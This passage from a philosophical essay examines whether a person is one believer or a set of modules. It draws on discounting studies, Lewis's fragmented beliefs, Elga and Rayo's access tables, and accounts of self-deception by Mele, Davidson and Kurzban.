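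Comparisons of impatient and patient choices gave the two-system theory much weaker support. If two systems compete, reward regions should be more active when people take the money early, and frontal control regions should be more active when they wait. Across 14 studies, choosing the earlier reward produced one small cluster of activity, outside the regions the theory predicted. Choosing the later reward produced a larger cluster in the part of the brain that controls the hand. In most of the studies behind that cluster, people pressed a button with the middle finger to wait and with the index finger to take the earlier reward. Another 20 studies found no regions that were more active during impatient choices.

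Kable is one of the paper's four authors and has a stake in the result, but the team registered its plan in advance and a second statistical method gave much the same answer. An earlier pooled analysis found the regions the two-system theory predicts, but it had only seven studies of patient choices, against 24 here. Lakhani and colleagues also found that the mere presence of an immediate reward reliably activates part of the medial prefrontal cortex, as McClure and colleagues had reported. Either theory can explain this, since immediate rewards are worth more. *Charting the brain networks of impulsivity* (2024) pooled results of this kind with results about which option people chose, and the finding means that researchers shouldn't do so.

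All 80 studies used money, so their results may not apply to temptations like food. A study that used cigarettes did find differences between impatient and patient choices, so the question is still open for things people crave. For money, though, the evidence now clearly favours one valuation system over two. The frontal regions once thought to be the patient system seem to respond mainly to how hard the choice is.

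### Who turns the lock?

Even if the scans had supported two valuation systems, both could still have had access to all the same facts, like the two selves that bargained over the beers. The lock is better evidence on whether the systems are isolated from each other. The person who locks the refrigerator in the evening knows what is in it, what they will want at midnight, and that the lock will make it harder to get. In the arrowhead illusion, the person's knowledge that the lines were equal never reached the process that fixed how long they looked. Here, facts about the supposed midnight system do reach the evening one, which uses them to make a plan.

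Fodor and Kurzban disagree about whether there must be a single self who does the planning. Fodor held that if his head contained a community of computers, "there had also better be somebody who is in charge", and that it had better be him. Kurzban (2011) replies that he doesn't know what Fodor means by "somebody", "in charge" or "me".

On the modular account, the modules concerned with health lock the refrigerator. They can do so in the evening because few cues then favor competing modules, and no module has to be permanently in charge. Similarly, a company's finance department can lock the stationery cupboard against the sales department without the chief executive knowing. This account is coherent, and it has an advantage over the idea of a planner, because a planner who was in charge wouldn't need a lock.

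But the module with the key has to predict the person's behaviour hours ahead, understand how locks work and care about the person's health in ten years. The midnight eater has nearly all the same knowledge and abilities, and differs from the module with the key only over whether to have a snack. The eater remembers why the door is locked, may know where the key is, and could explain the arrangement to a visitor.

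The person who locks the refrigerator and the midnight eater agree about most snacks. If the midnight eater were an agent with lasting goals of its own, we would expect it to take precautions too, such as cutting a spare key for next week. Some people probably do, but the more familiar midnight resolution is to start the diet tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting predicts this resolution, since the diet always looks better from far enough away. The pair of systems in the table above predicts it too, because the impatient system gives next week little weight.

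*Bloodhounds and Bulldogs* (Cunningham 2024) describes two ways in which part of a mind might be closed off, and its comparison fits the refrigerator better than the idea of two agents does. A person following a bloodhound relies on information that only the dog has, while a bulldog drags its owner where it wants to go. Illusions are like the bloodhound, because the visual system draws conclusions from evidence the person can't inspect. The refrigerator is like the bulldog. Appetite is encapsulated in the sense that it doesn't yield to good reasons, but the person knows exactly what the appetite is for and can plan around it. The refrigerator therefore supports Kurzban's case for a module for wanting food, but not for a second agent with its own beliefs.

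One of Schelling's examples is harder to explain if the mind is a single agent. As a boy he saw a film about Admiral Byrd's Antarctic expedition and learned that Byrd had toughened himself in childhood by going out into the cold in shirtsleeves. Schelling resolved to sleep with one blanket too few. In the night he woke up too cold to get another, and resolved to put the missing blanket back the next day. By bedtime he was warm again and thinking of Antarctica, so he left it off.

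Discounting doesn't explain this, because the boy wanted different things for the same future nights when he was warm and when he was cold. Nor did he lack the facts when he was warm, since he had been cold the night before and presumably remembered it. Perhaps he valued toughness more when he was warm, so his preferences changed with his temperature. Or perhaps he remembered being cold but couldn't recall how bad it felt, so at nine in the evening he couldn't use what he had learned at three in the morning. Standing outside in his pyjamas for five minutes before he chose his blankets might have shown which explanation was right.

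## Whether a person has one set of beliefs

On a warm evening, Schelling may have been unable to use something he had learned on a cold night. The philosopher David Lewis had a similar difficulty with the layout of Princeton. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), he recalls that he used to think Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and the two were roughly parallel.

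He used "roughly" to mean within 20 degrees. If the street was at most 20 degrees off east–west and the railway at most 20 degrees off north–south, the angle between them was at least 90 − 20 − 20 = 50 degrees, so at least one of his three beliefs had to be false.

Someone who is unsure can hold three such beliefs without confusion. At most two of the statements can be true, so a sensible person's probabilities for them can't add up to more than 2. That person could be two-thirds sure of each statement but not 95 per cent sure of each, because those probabilities would add up to 2.85. Unless Lewis was fairly doubtful, no single consistent set of beliefs describes him.

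An inconsistent set does no better, because in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction. Suppose the street and the railway are parallel and also aren't. Since they are parallel, either they are parallel or cows can fly. But they aren't parallel, so cows can fly. If Lewis had believed everything that followed from his three beliefs together, he would have believed that cows can fly, and he didn't.

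Some logicians deal with this by rejecting steps in the argument. Lewis kept the logic and proposed that his beliefs had been divided into overlapping groups, each consistent, which guided him in different situations. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, imagines that Lewis would point across the street if asked on Nassau Street which way was north, but along the track if asked on the train. In both places he would say that the street and the railway were parallel. Two maps, one for each place, would explain his answers.

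| Where Lewis is | Direction of Nassau Street | Direction of the railway |
|---|---|---|
| On Nassau Street | East–west | East–west |
| On the train | North–south | North–south |

He reasons from one map at a time, so he never reaches the conclusion about cows. In Lewis's account, a person believes whatever at least one of the maps implies. He therefore believed each of his three statements but not the single statement that joins them with "and", since neither map implies all three.

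Egan also explains why it wouldn't help to say that Lewis had a single, contradictory map. It is unclear how a person with such a map would behave, but presumably they would hesitate or choose directions at random. Lewis instead behaved sensibly, using one map in one place and another elsewhere. When he finally put the two together, he concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

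### The case for one believer

Lewis's mistake shows that one consistent set of beliefs can't always describe a person. This doesn't mean there were two believers, and three philosophers give reasons to think there is normally only one.

Donald Davidson argues that a belief's content depends on its connections with other beliefs. In *Problems of Rationality* (Davidson, 2004), he describes a man called Roger who intends to pass an examination by memorising the Koran. We can't credit Roger with that intention unless we also think he wants to pass and believes that memorising will help. Similarly, if somebody said that a street ran east–west but expected the setting sun to shine across it, and couldn't say which end was nearer the sea to the east, we would doubt that they meant what we mean by "east". A person can therefore hold a few contradictory beliefs only if most of their beliefs fit together.

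O'Brien (2006), in *Gullible Yet Intelligible*, objects that Davidson requires too much consistency. He imagines a community whose members feel a moral duty to believe whatever anyone tells them, and who therefore have contradictory beliefs about many things. We can still understand them, because we know how they came by their beliefs. That seems right, but a member who has heard both that a bridge is safe and that it isn't must still either cross it or not. If they cross on some days and not on others, we will want to know what makes the difference, as we did with Lewis. The example is a stronger objection to Davidson's requirement that beliefs be consistent than to his requirement that they connect with one another and with action.

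Dennett's reason is that having beliefs is roughly a matter of behaving in ways that others can reliably predict by crediting you with beliefs and wishes, which usually works for a whole person. But in Lewis's case we predict better with two maps and a note of where he is than with one map, so Dennett's test supports one set of beliefs only as a very good approximation.

Fodor argues in the London Review of Books that modules would keep compatible beliefs apart as well as contradictory ones. Kurzban can say that nobody believes both P and not-P, because one module believes P, another believes not-P, and none believes both. Fodor points out that the same would then be true of any P and Q. Yet people who believe P and Q separately usually also believe P-and-Q, and act on it successfully when a lot is at stake.

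Strictly, a sensible person can believe P and believe Q without believing P-and-Q. Suppose that believing something means being at least 90 per cent sure of it, and that P and Q are independent and each has a probability of 0.95. P-and-Q then has a probability of 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, which is just enough to count as a belief. With a third such belief, the probability that all are true falls to 0.86, which is too low. With fourteen, it is 0.49, so the list is more likely to contain a mistake than not. In a lottery with 20 tickets and one winner, it is reasonable to be 95 per cent sure that any given ticket will lose, although they can't all lose.

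Failing to join one's beliefs therefore doesn't prove that the mind is divided. But Fodor's problem remains, because something still has to combine the two probabilities to get 0.90. A module that assigned P a probability of 0.95 but had no information about Q couldn't do that.

Mercier's reasoning module, which accepts beliefs on any subject, could join beliefs as well as Fodor's executive could. Fodor writes that the executive adds P-and-Q to the list whenever it finds P and Q there. Taken literally, this rule would add 1,013 beliefs to a list of ten, one for each combination of two or more. Any real executive has to wait until a question calls for particular beliefs, and it will sometimes fail to find them. Fodor's argument does show that most of what a person believes must be available for joining when needed, which is hard to reconcile with a mind of isolated modules, but it doesn't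 establish that there is somebody in charge.

### Can a module have beliefs?

According to Fodor, Kurzban holds that, strictly speaking, modules believe things and people don't. Kurzban mocks philosophers who worry about contradictions within one mind. One of them imagined two subsystems with different beliefs but ruled this out because "the person cannot, of course, be both". Kurzban has a point, because if the person isn't identical with either subsystem, a disagreement between them is no more paradoxical than a disagreement between neighbours.

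This removes the paradox only if a subsystem can believe things. Davidson would say that it can't. According to the philosopher Marcia Cavell's introduction to his essays, Davidson holds that a thinker must understand what a mistake is, and that only creatures who communicate with others can. He also holds that a computer may contain representations of information or strategies without our being entitled to say that it has the information or strategies. A mechanism that estimates the lengths of lines would clearly fail these conditions. But babies and guppies apparently would too, so the conditions are too strict to settle the matter.

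Dennett's standard is easier to meet, but modules also do poorly by it, because attributing beliefs to a mechanism explains less the narrower its job is. If a person believes that one plank is longer than another, we can predict a good deal of what they will do with the planks. If we attribute the same belief to the length-estimating mechanism, we can predict only the signal it will send, which we could already predict from the fact that it represents one plank as longer.

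Kurzban's press secretary is a better candidate for a module with beliefs. It can talk about any subject, answer questions and meet objections, and we could predict much of what it does by crediting it with beliefs. But it could also have contradictory beliefs. Lewis could have told a visitor on Nassau Street that the railway ran east–west and told a fellow passenger on the train that it ran north–south. If the press secretary produced both answers, assigning beliefs to modules would not explain the contradiction. We would have to suppose that there are two press secretaries, or that one uses different information in different places, and the second explanation would work just as well for a whole person.

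### Available for one task and not for another

Fragmentation is the view that one person's beliefs are stored or used in separate groups, each internally consistent but not always consistent with the others. Lewis and the philosopher Robert Stalnaker developed it in the early 1980s. In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) introduce their version with the puzzle of whether any English word ends in "mt".

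The answer is "dreamt". Nearly everyone who has to think about the puzzle already knew that word and could spell it, so they had all the information they needed. According to Elga and Rayo, the information was available for writing the word but not for answering the question. Solving the puzzle made it available for both.

They compare this to a printed telephone directory. Someone who has a name can find the number in a book of 50,000 entries in at most 16 steps, by opening it in the middle and repeatedly halving what is left. Someone who has only the number must read 25,000 entries on average to find the name. Hackers in the early 1980s therefore prized reverse directories, which listed the same entries in order of number.

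Elga and Rayo describe a person's mind with an access table, in which each row pairs a kind of choice with the information available for it. In their example, Jack can't say who lives in apartment 23-H, but when asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately answers that she is the person in 23-H. If we simply say that he believes Beatrice Ogden lives there, we will wrongly expect him to answer both questions, and if we say that he doesn't, we will wrongly expect him to answer neither.

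Another of their characters is a witness to a crime who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups but helps a police artist to draw a fat man without a beard. Saying that she believes both that the criminal had a beard and that he didn't doesn't distinguish her from a second witness who picks beardless men and describes a bearded one. An access table does, because it specifies which information each witness uses for which task.

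The directory is a single book, so it also shows that access can be limited without the store being divided. A unitary agent would use all its relevant information. People who miss "dreamt" don't, but they may still have one store of information. Lewis left both possibilities open, writing that something about how the beliefs are stored or used keeps them from appearing all at once. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* argues that we should distinguish fragmentation from a rival explanation, on which limited access comes from how people process the information they have. The witness seems more divided than Jack, since she finds an answer each time and the answers conflict. But one store could contain both answers, as a directory might list the same person at two addresses.

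Elga and Rayo's most useful example for Kurzban is riding a bicycle. To turn right, a rider normally begins by steering slightly left. All competent cyclists do this, but most say they begin by steering right. Accurate information seems to guide what these healthy people do while they sincerely say the opposite, which is the combination Kurzban needs.

There are two reasons not to make too much of the cycling example. A rider may learn to respond correctly to the bicycle's lean without representing the rule in their head. And a cyclist who describes the movement wrongly can easily correct the mistake by reading about it or watching their own hands. So whatever keeps the skill out of speech doesn't stop the talking system from learning the same fact in other ways.

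### Do fragments explain anything?

Norby argues in *Against fragmentation* that talk of fragments only redescribes the behaviour it is meant to explain. His first objection is that psychologists haven't found any divisions in the mind that would serve as fragments. The best candidates are memory systems, such as the apparently separate ones for living things and for objects like tools. But contradictions can arise within one of these systems. Somebody might believe that octopuses have eight legs, that they aren't arachnids, and that everything with eight legs is an arachnid. A picture of an octopus may bring to mind what this person knows about octopuses but not their ideas about spiders, although the same memory system holds both.

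Norby's second objection is that the theory is trivial unless we can identify fragments independently of the behaviour. Suppose we say that people act on a belief whenever the fragment containing it is active. If "active" just means that the person is acting on the beliefs in that fragment, we have said only that people act on a belief when they act on it. If we instead find out by experiment which cues bring which beliefs to mind, Norby argues, the cues would explain the behaviour and we could drop the fragments.

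Egan calls the threat of triviality an urgent problem and mentions two ways of answering it. The philosophers Joseph Bendana and Eric Mandelbaum favour tying fragments to the structures in which the mind really stores its beliefs, which means accepting Norby's demand and leaving psychologists to meet it. Elga and Rayo take the other route and say that the rows of an access table aren't meant to correspond to modules or any other parts of the mind. They compare this to a theory of rational choice, which can assign a person probabilities without specifying how the brain encodes them. A good table accounts for as much of the person's behaviour as possible with rows broad enough to reveal a pattern.

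This standard answers the charge of triviality. Suppose we ask Lewis the way to ten places, once on Nassau Street and once on the train. Two maps predict all twenty answers, and any of the predictions could be wrong. On the train, for example, he should say that Nassau Street runs north–south, contradicting what he says when he is standing on it. If we needed a new row for every answer, we would only have a list of his answers, and Norby would be right.

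Real people's beliefs may not come in such neat sets. Norby's octopus suggests that cues bring beliefs to mind one at a time. The words "Nassau Street" are a cue, so Lewis might have said on the train that the railway ran north–south and, a moment later, that the street ran east–west. He would probably then have noticed the problem. Elga and Rayo cite experiments by the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky and his colleagues in which people use different knowledge in different contexts, even in their own field of expertise. The experiments are some evidence for sets, but how often beliefs are grouped this way remains to be measured.

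Norby also objects that fragmentation makes belief too easy to have. Suppose you tell me that the man with the gold tooth stole your hat. I know the tooth isn't gold, but I go along with the description to keep the conversation moving. In that conversation I act as if the tooth were gold, so if believing something requires acting on it only in some circumstances, I would count as believing that the tooth is gold.

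This is a problem for Lewis, who counts whatever belongs to any one fragment as a belief. Elga and Rayo reject that principle and say that a person believes something if the access table predicts enough of what people ordinarily expect from someone with that belief. I wouldn't tell the police to look for a man with a gold tooth, so on their view I don't believe that he has one. A drawback of their view is that some questions about belief have no definite answer. Lewis clearly believed that the street and the railway were parallel, because he acted on that everywhere, but whether he believed that the street ran east–west depends on how much of his behaviour that information governed.

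Elga and Rayo (2021) later turned the idea into a theory of rational choice in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*. On their theory, a person has a separate set of probabilities for each kind of choice, and should choose the option with the highest expected value according to the set for that choice. As the person's attention shifts, further obvious logical facts become available. Suppose someone offers you either $1 now or $10 for naming a word that ends in "mt" within five seconds. If you think you have a 5 per cent chance of finding one in time, the second offer is worth 50 cents to you, and you should take the dollar. A perfectly unified agent who could spell "dreamt" would take the other offer, but you haven't made a mistake in choosing the dollar. The theory improves on those that treat every lapse of memory as irrational, but the rows in a person's table still have to be worked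 out by other means.

### Deceiving oneself

Contradictory beliefs matter most when people seem to want them. Philosophers traditionally modelled self-deception on lying to somebody else, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes two paradoxes that result. A liar believes the truth and the victim believes the lie, so someone who lied to themselves would have to believe both. A liar also has to hide the plan from the victim, which is hard when the liar and the victim are the same person.

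Sometimes the passage of time is enough to avoid both paradoxes. An official who has broken the law could destroy the records and write false diary entries, expecting to forget all about it, and sincerely plead innocence a year later. But most self-deception is quicker and less deliberate. The encyclopedia describes a student called Ellen, who says she is doing well in biology. She never looks at her test results, hurries away when her teacher tries to talk to her, and ignores an email about her performance, which she dreads opening.

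The philosopher Alfred Mele explains such cases with one believer and no plan to deceive. On his account, people's desires bias how they treat evidence, and they end up with a false belief that the evidence doesn't support. They needn't also believe the truth. Ellen might be 70 per cent sure that she is passing, which is enough for her to say she is doing well, but a 30 per cent chance of bad news still makes her dread the email.

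Mele also has an explanation of why wishes bias people only some of the time. A man who loves a certain chocolate will want strong evidence before he believes that its makers exploit farmers, because he would hate to give it up for nothing. If he worked for a fair-trade organisation, wrongly trusting the makers could ruin his reputation, so he would be readier to believe they were guilty. The same explanation covers unwelcome beliefs. A jealous husband may suspect his wife on flimsy evidence because he dreads being made a fool of more than he dreads suspecting her wrongly.

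Davidson thought that some self-deceivers do believe both things. On his view, Ellen gets herself to believe she is passing because she believes she is failing. The first belief causes the second without being a reason for it, whereas beliefs normally cause others by supporting them. To allow for such causes, Davidson divides the mind into partly independent structures of beliefs, desires and memories. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception*, he held that a person can believe P and also believe not-P, as long as the two beliefs stay separate, but cannot believe P-and-not-P. He denied that this division created several agents, and compared the self-deceiver's mind to "a brain suffering from a perhaps self-inflicted lobotomy".

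Several critics think Davidson didn't need to divide the mind or wasn't entitled to. Ota (2005), in *不合理な信念はいかにして説明されるか* (roughly, "How can we explain irrational beliefs?"), argues that partitions conflict with Davidson's own claim that each belief depends on its place in the whole. The conflict may not be serious, because if the parts of Ellen's mind shared nearly all their beliefs, as Lewis's two maps shared the belief that the lines were parallel, each belief would still have many others to depend on. Henden, in *Weakness of Will and Divisions of the Mind*, considers another kind of irrationality, acting against one's better judgement, and finds no support for explaining it by dividing the mind into parts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, even philosophers who think self-deception is intentional agree that we should explain it only with divisions we already need to explain ordinary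 behaviour.

Kurzban (2011), in *Two problems with “self-deception”*, doubts that there is a self to be deceived. On a modular account, one system in Ellen has registered her poor results and keeps her away from the email, so the system that controls speech never receives the information. This avoids both paradoxes. However, to recognise which messages contain bad news and predict what would happen if she read them, the first system needs a lot of information about biology tests, teachers and Ellen herself. Her dread also shows that some warning has reached her. The jealous husband is a problem for Kurzban too, because believing that his wife is unfaithful hardly helps him to impress anyone. Kurzban could attribute that belief to a system for guarding against infidelity, but then the press secretary would be repeating an unflattering story that it had good reason to suppress.

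A fragmentation theorist would say that the information about Ellen's results is available to her when she decides whether to open an email but not when a friend asks how biology is going. We need this kind of division anyway, since Jack's memory works the same way. But Jack has no motive for forgetting who lives in 23-H. Fragmentation describes Ellen's state of mind without explaining how she got into it, and Mele's account of motives and costs could explain that.

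In principle we could find out whether Ellen has one set of beliefs or two by offering her bets. If, while chatting about biology, she would stake $90 to win $10 on passing, that makes sense only if she is at least 90 per cent sure she will pass. If she would also pay $50 for a place in a resit that is worth $100 to her if she fails and nothing otherwise, that makes sense only if she thinks she has at least a 50 per cent chance of failing. No single probability justifies both choices, so if she made both and kept to them, Mele's idea of one believer with a suspicion wouldn't be enough to explain them. Most stories about self-deception don't contain anything so definite. In one of the standard examples, a cancer specialist denies that she is ill but draws up a detailed will, and even a small chance of dying is a good enough reason to do that.

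### Who is responsible for a contradiction?

If only modules have beliefs and no module contradicts itself, then nobody has broken the rule against contradicting oneself. This seems to conflict with the title of Kurzban's book, *Why Everyone (Else) Is a Hypocrite*, because calling someone a hypocrite implies that the same agent preaches and misbehaves. Kurzban could reply that we blame people because blame changes how they behave, whatever is going on inside them. That is a reasonable view of blame, but it gives us a reason to hold the whole person responsible, which he seemed to deny.

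If a person is a single believer, it is easier to say who is responsible for self-deception, but not always easy to justify holding that person responsible. If Ellen only wanted to feel better and never meant to mislead herself, she may seem a victim of her own wishes. The philosopher Kevin Lynch answers that self-deceivers usually form their false beliefs through things they do on purpose, such as looking for faults in unwelcome evidence. Ellen ignored the email on purpose. But some self-deceivers think they are looking for the truth when they pick the evidence apart, and it is less clear how much to blame them.

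Fragmentation theorists distinguish having inconsistent beliefs from how a person handles them. Egan argues that keeping beliefs apart can be sensible. Someone whose ways of forming beliefs are unreliable may do well to stop a doubtful belief from affecting the others. For example, a student persuaded by a philosophy class that nothing causes anything would do better not to rely on that conclusion when playing billiards. Keeping beliefs apart can also help a person ignore irrelevant ones, as when a driver in Baltimore doesn't think about the roads of New Brunswick.

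Lewis had no occasion to compare his two maps, so he did nothing wrong by not comparing them. He would have been at fault if he had noticed the conflict and kept both beliefs, or had settled it by picking whichever direction he liked. The better response is to weigh the evidence for each belief and give up the weaker one. Ellen is more open to criticism because she avoids situations where she would have to compare what she says with what she fears.

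There must be some degree of division beyond which it would be wrong to hold one person responsible for everything. Egan imagines a body that one agent controls by day and another by night, and admits he can't say exactly where the boundary lies. Ordinary lapses fall well short of it. A friend of his was watching a film when a power cut turned off the television, so the friend went upstairs to use the computer instead. When it didn't start, the friend was embarrassed, having known all along that it needed electricity. The embarrassment would make no sense if one agent had gone upstairs and another had known about the electricity.
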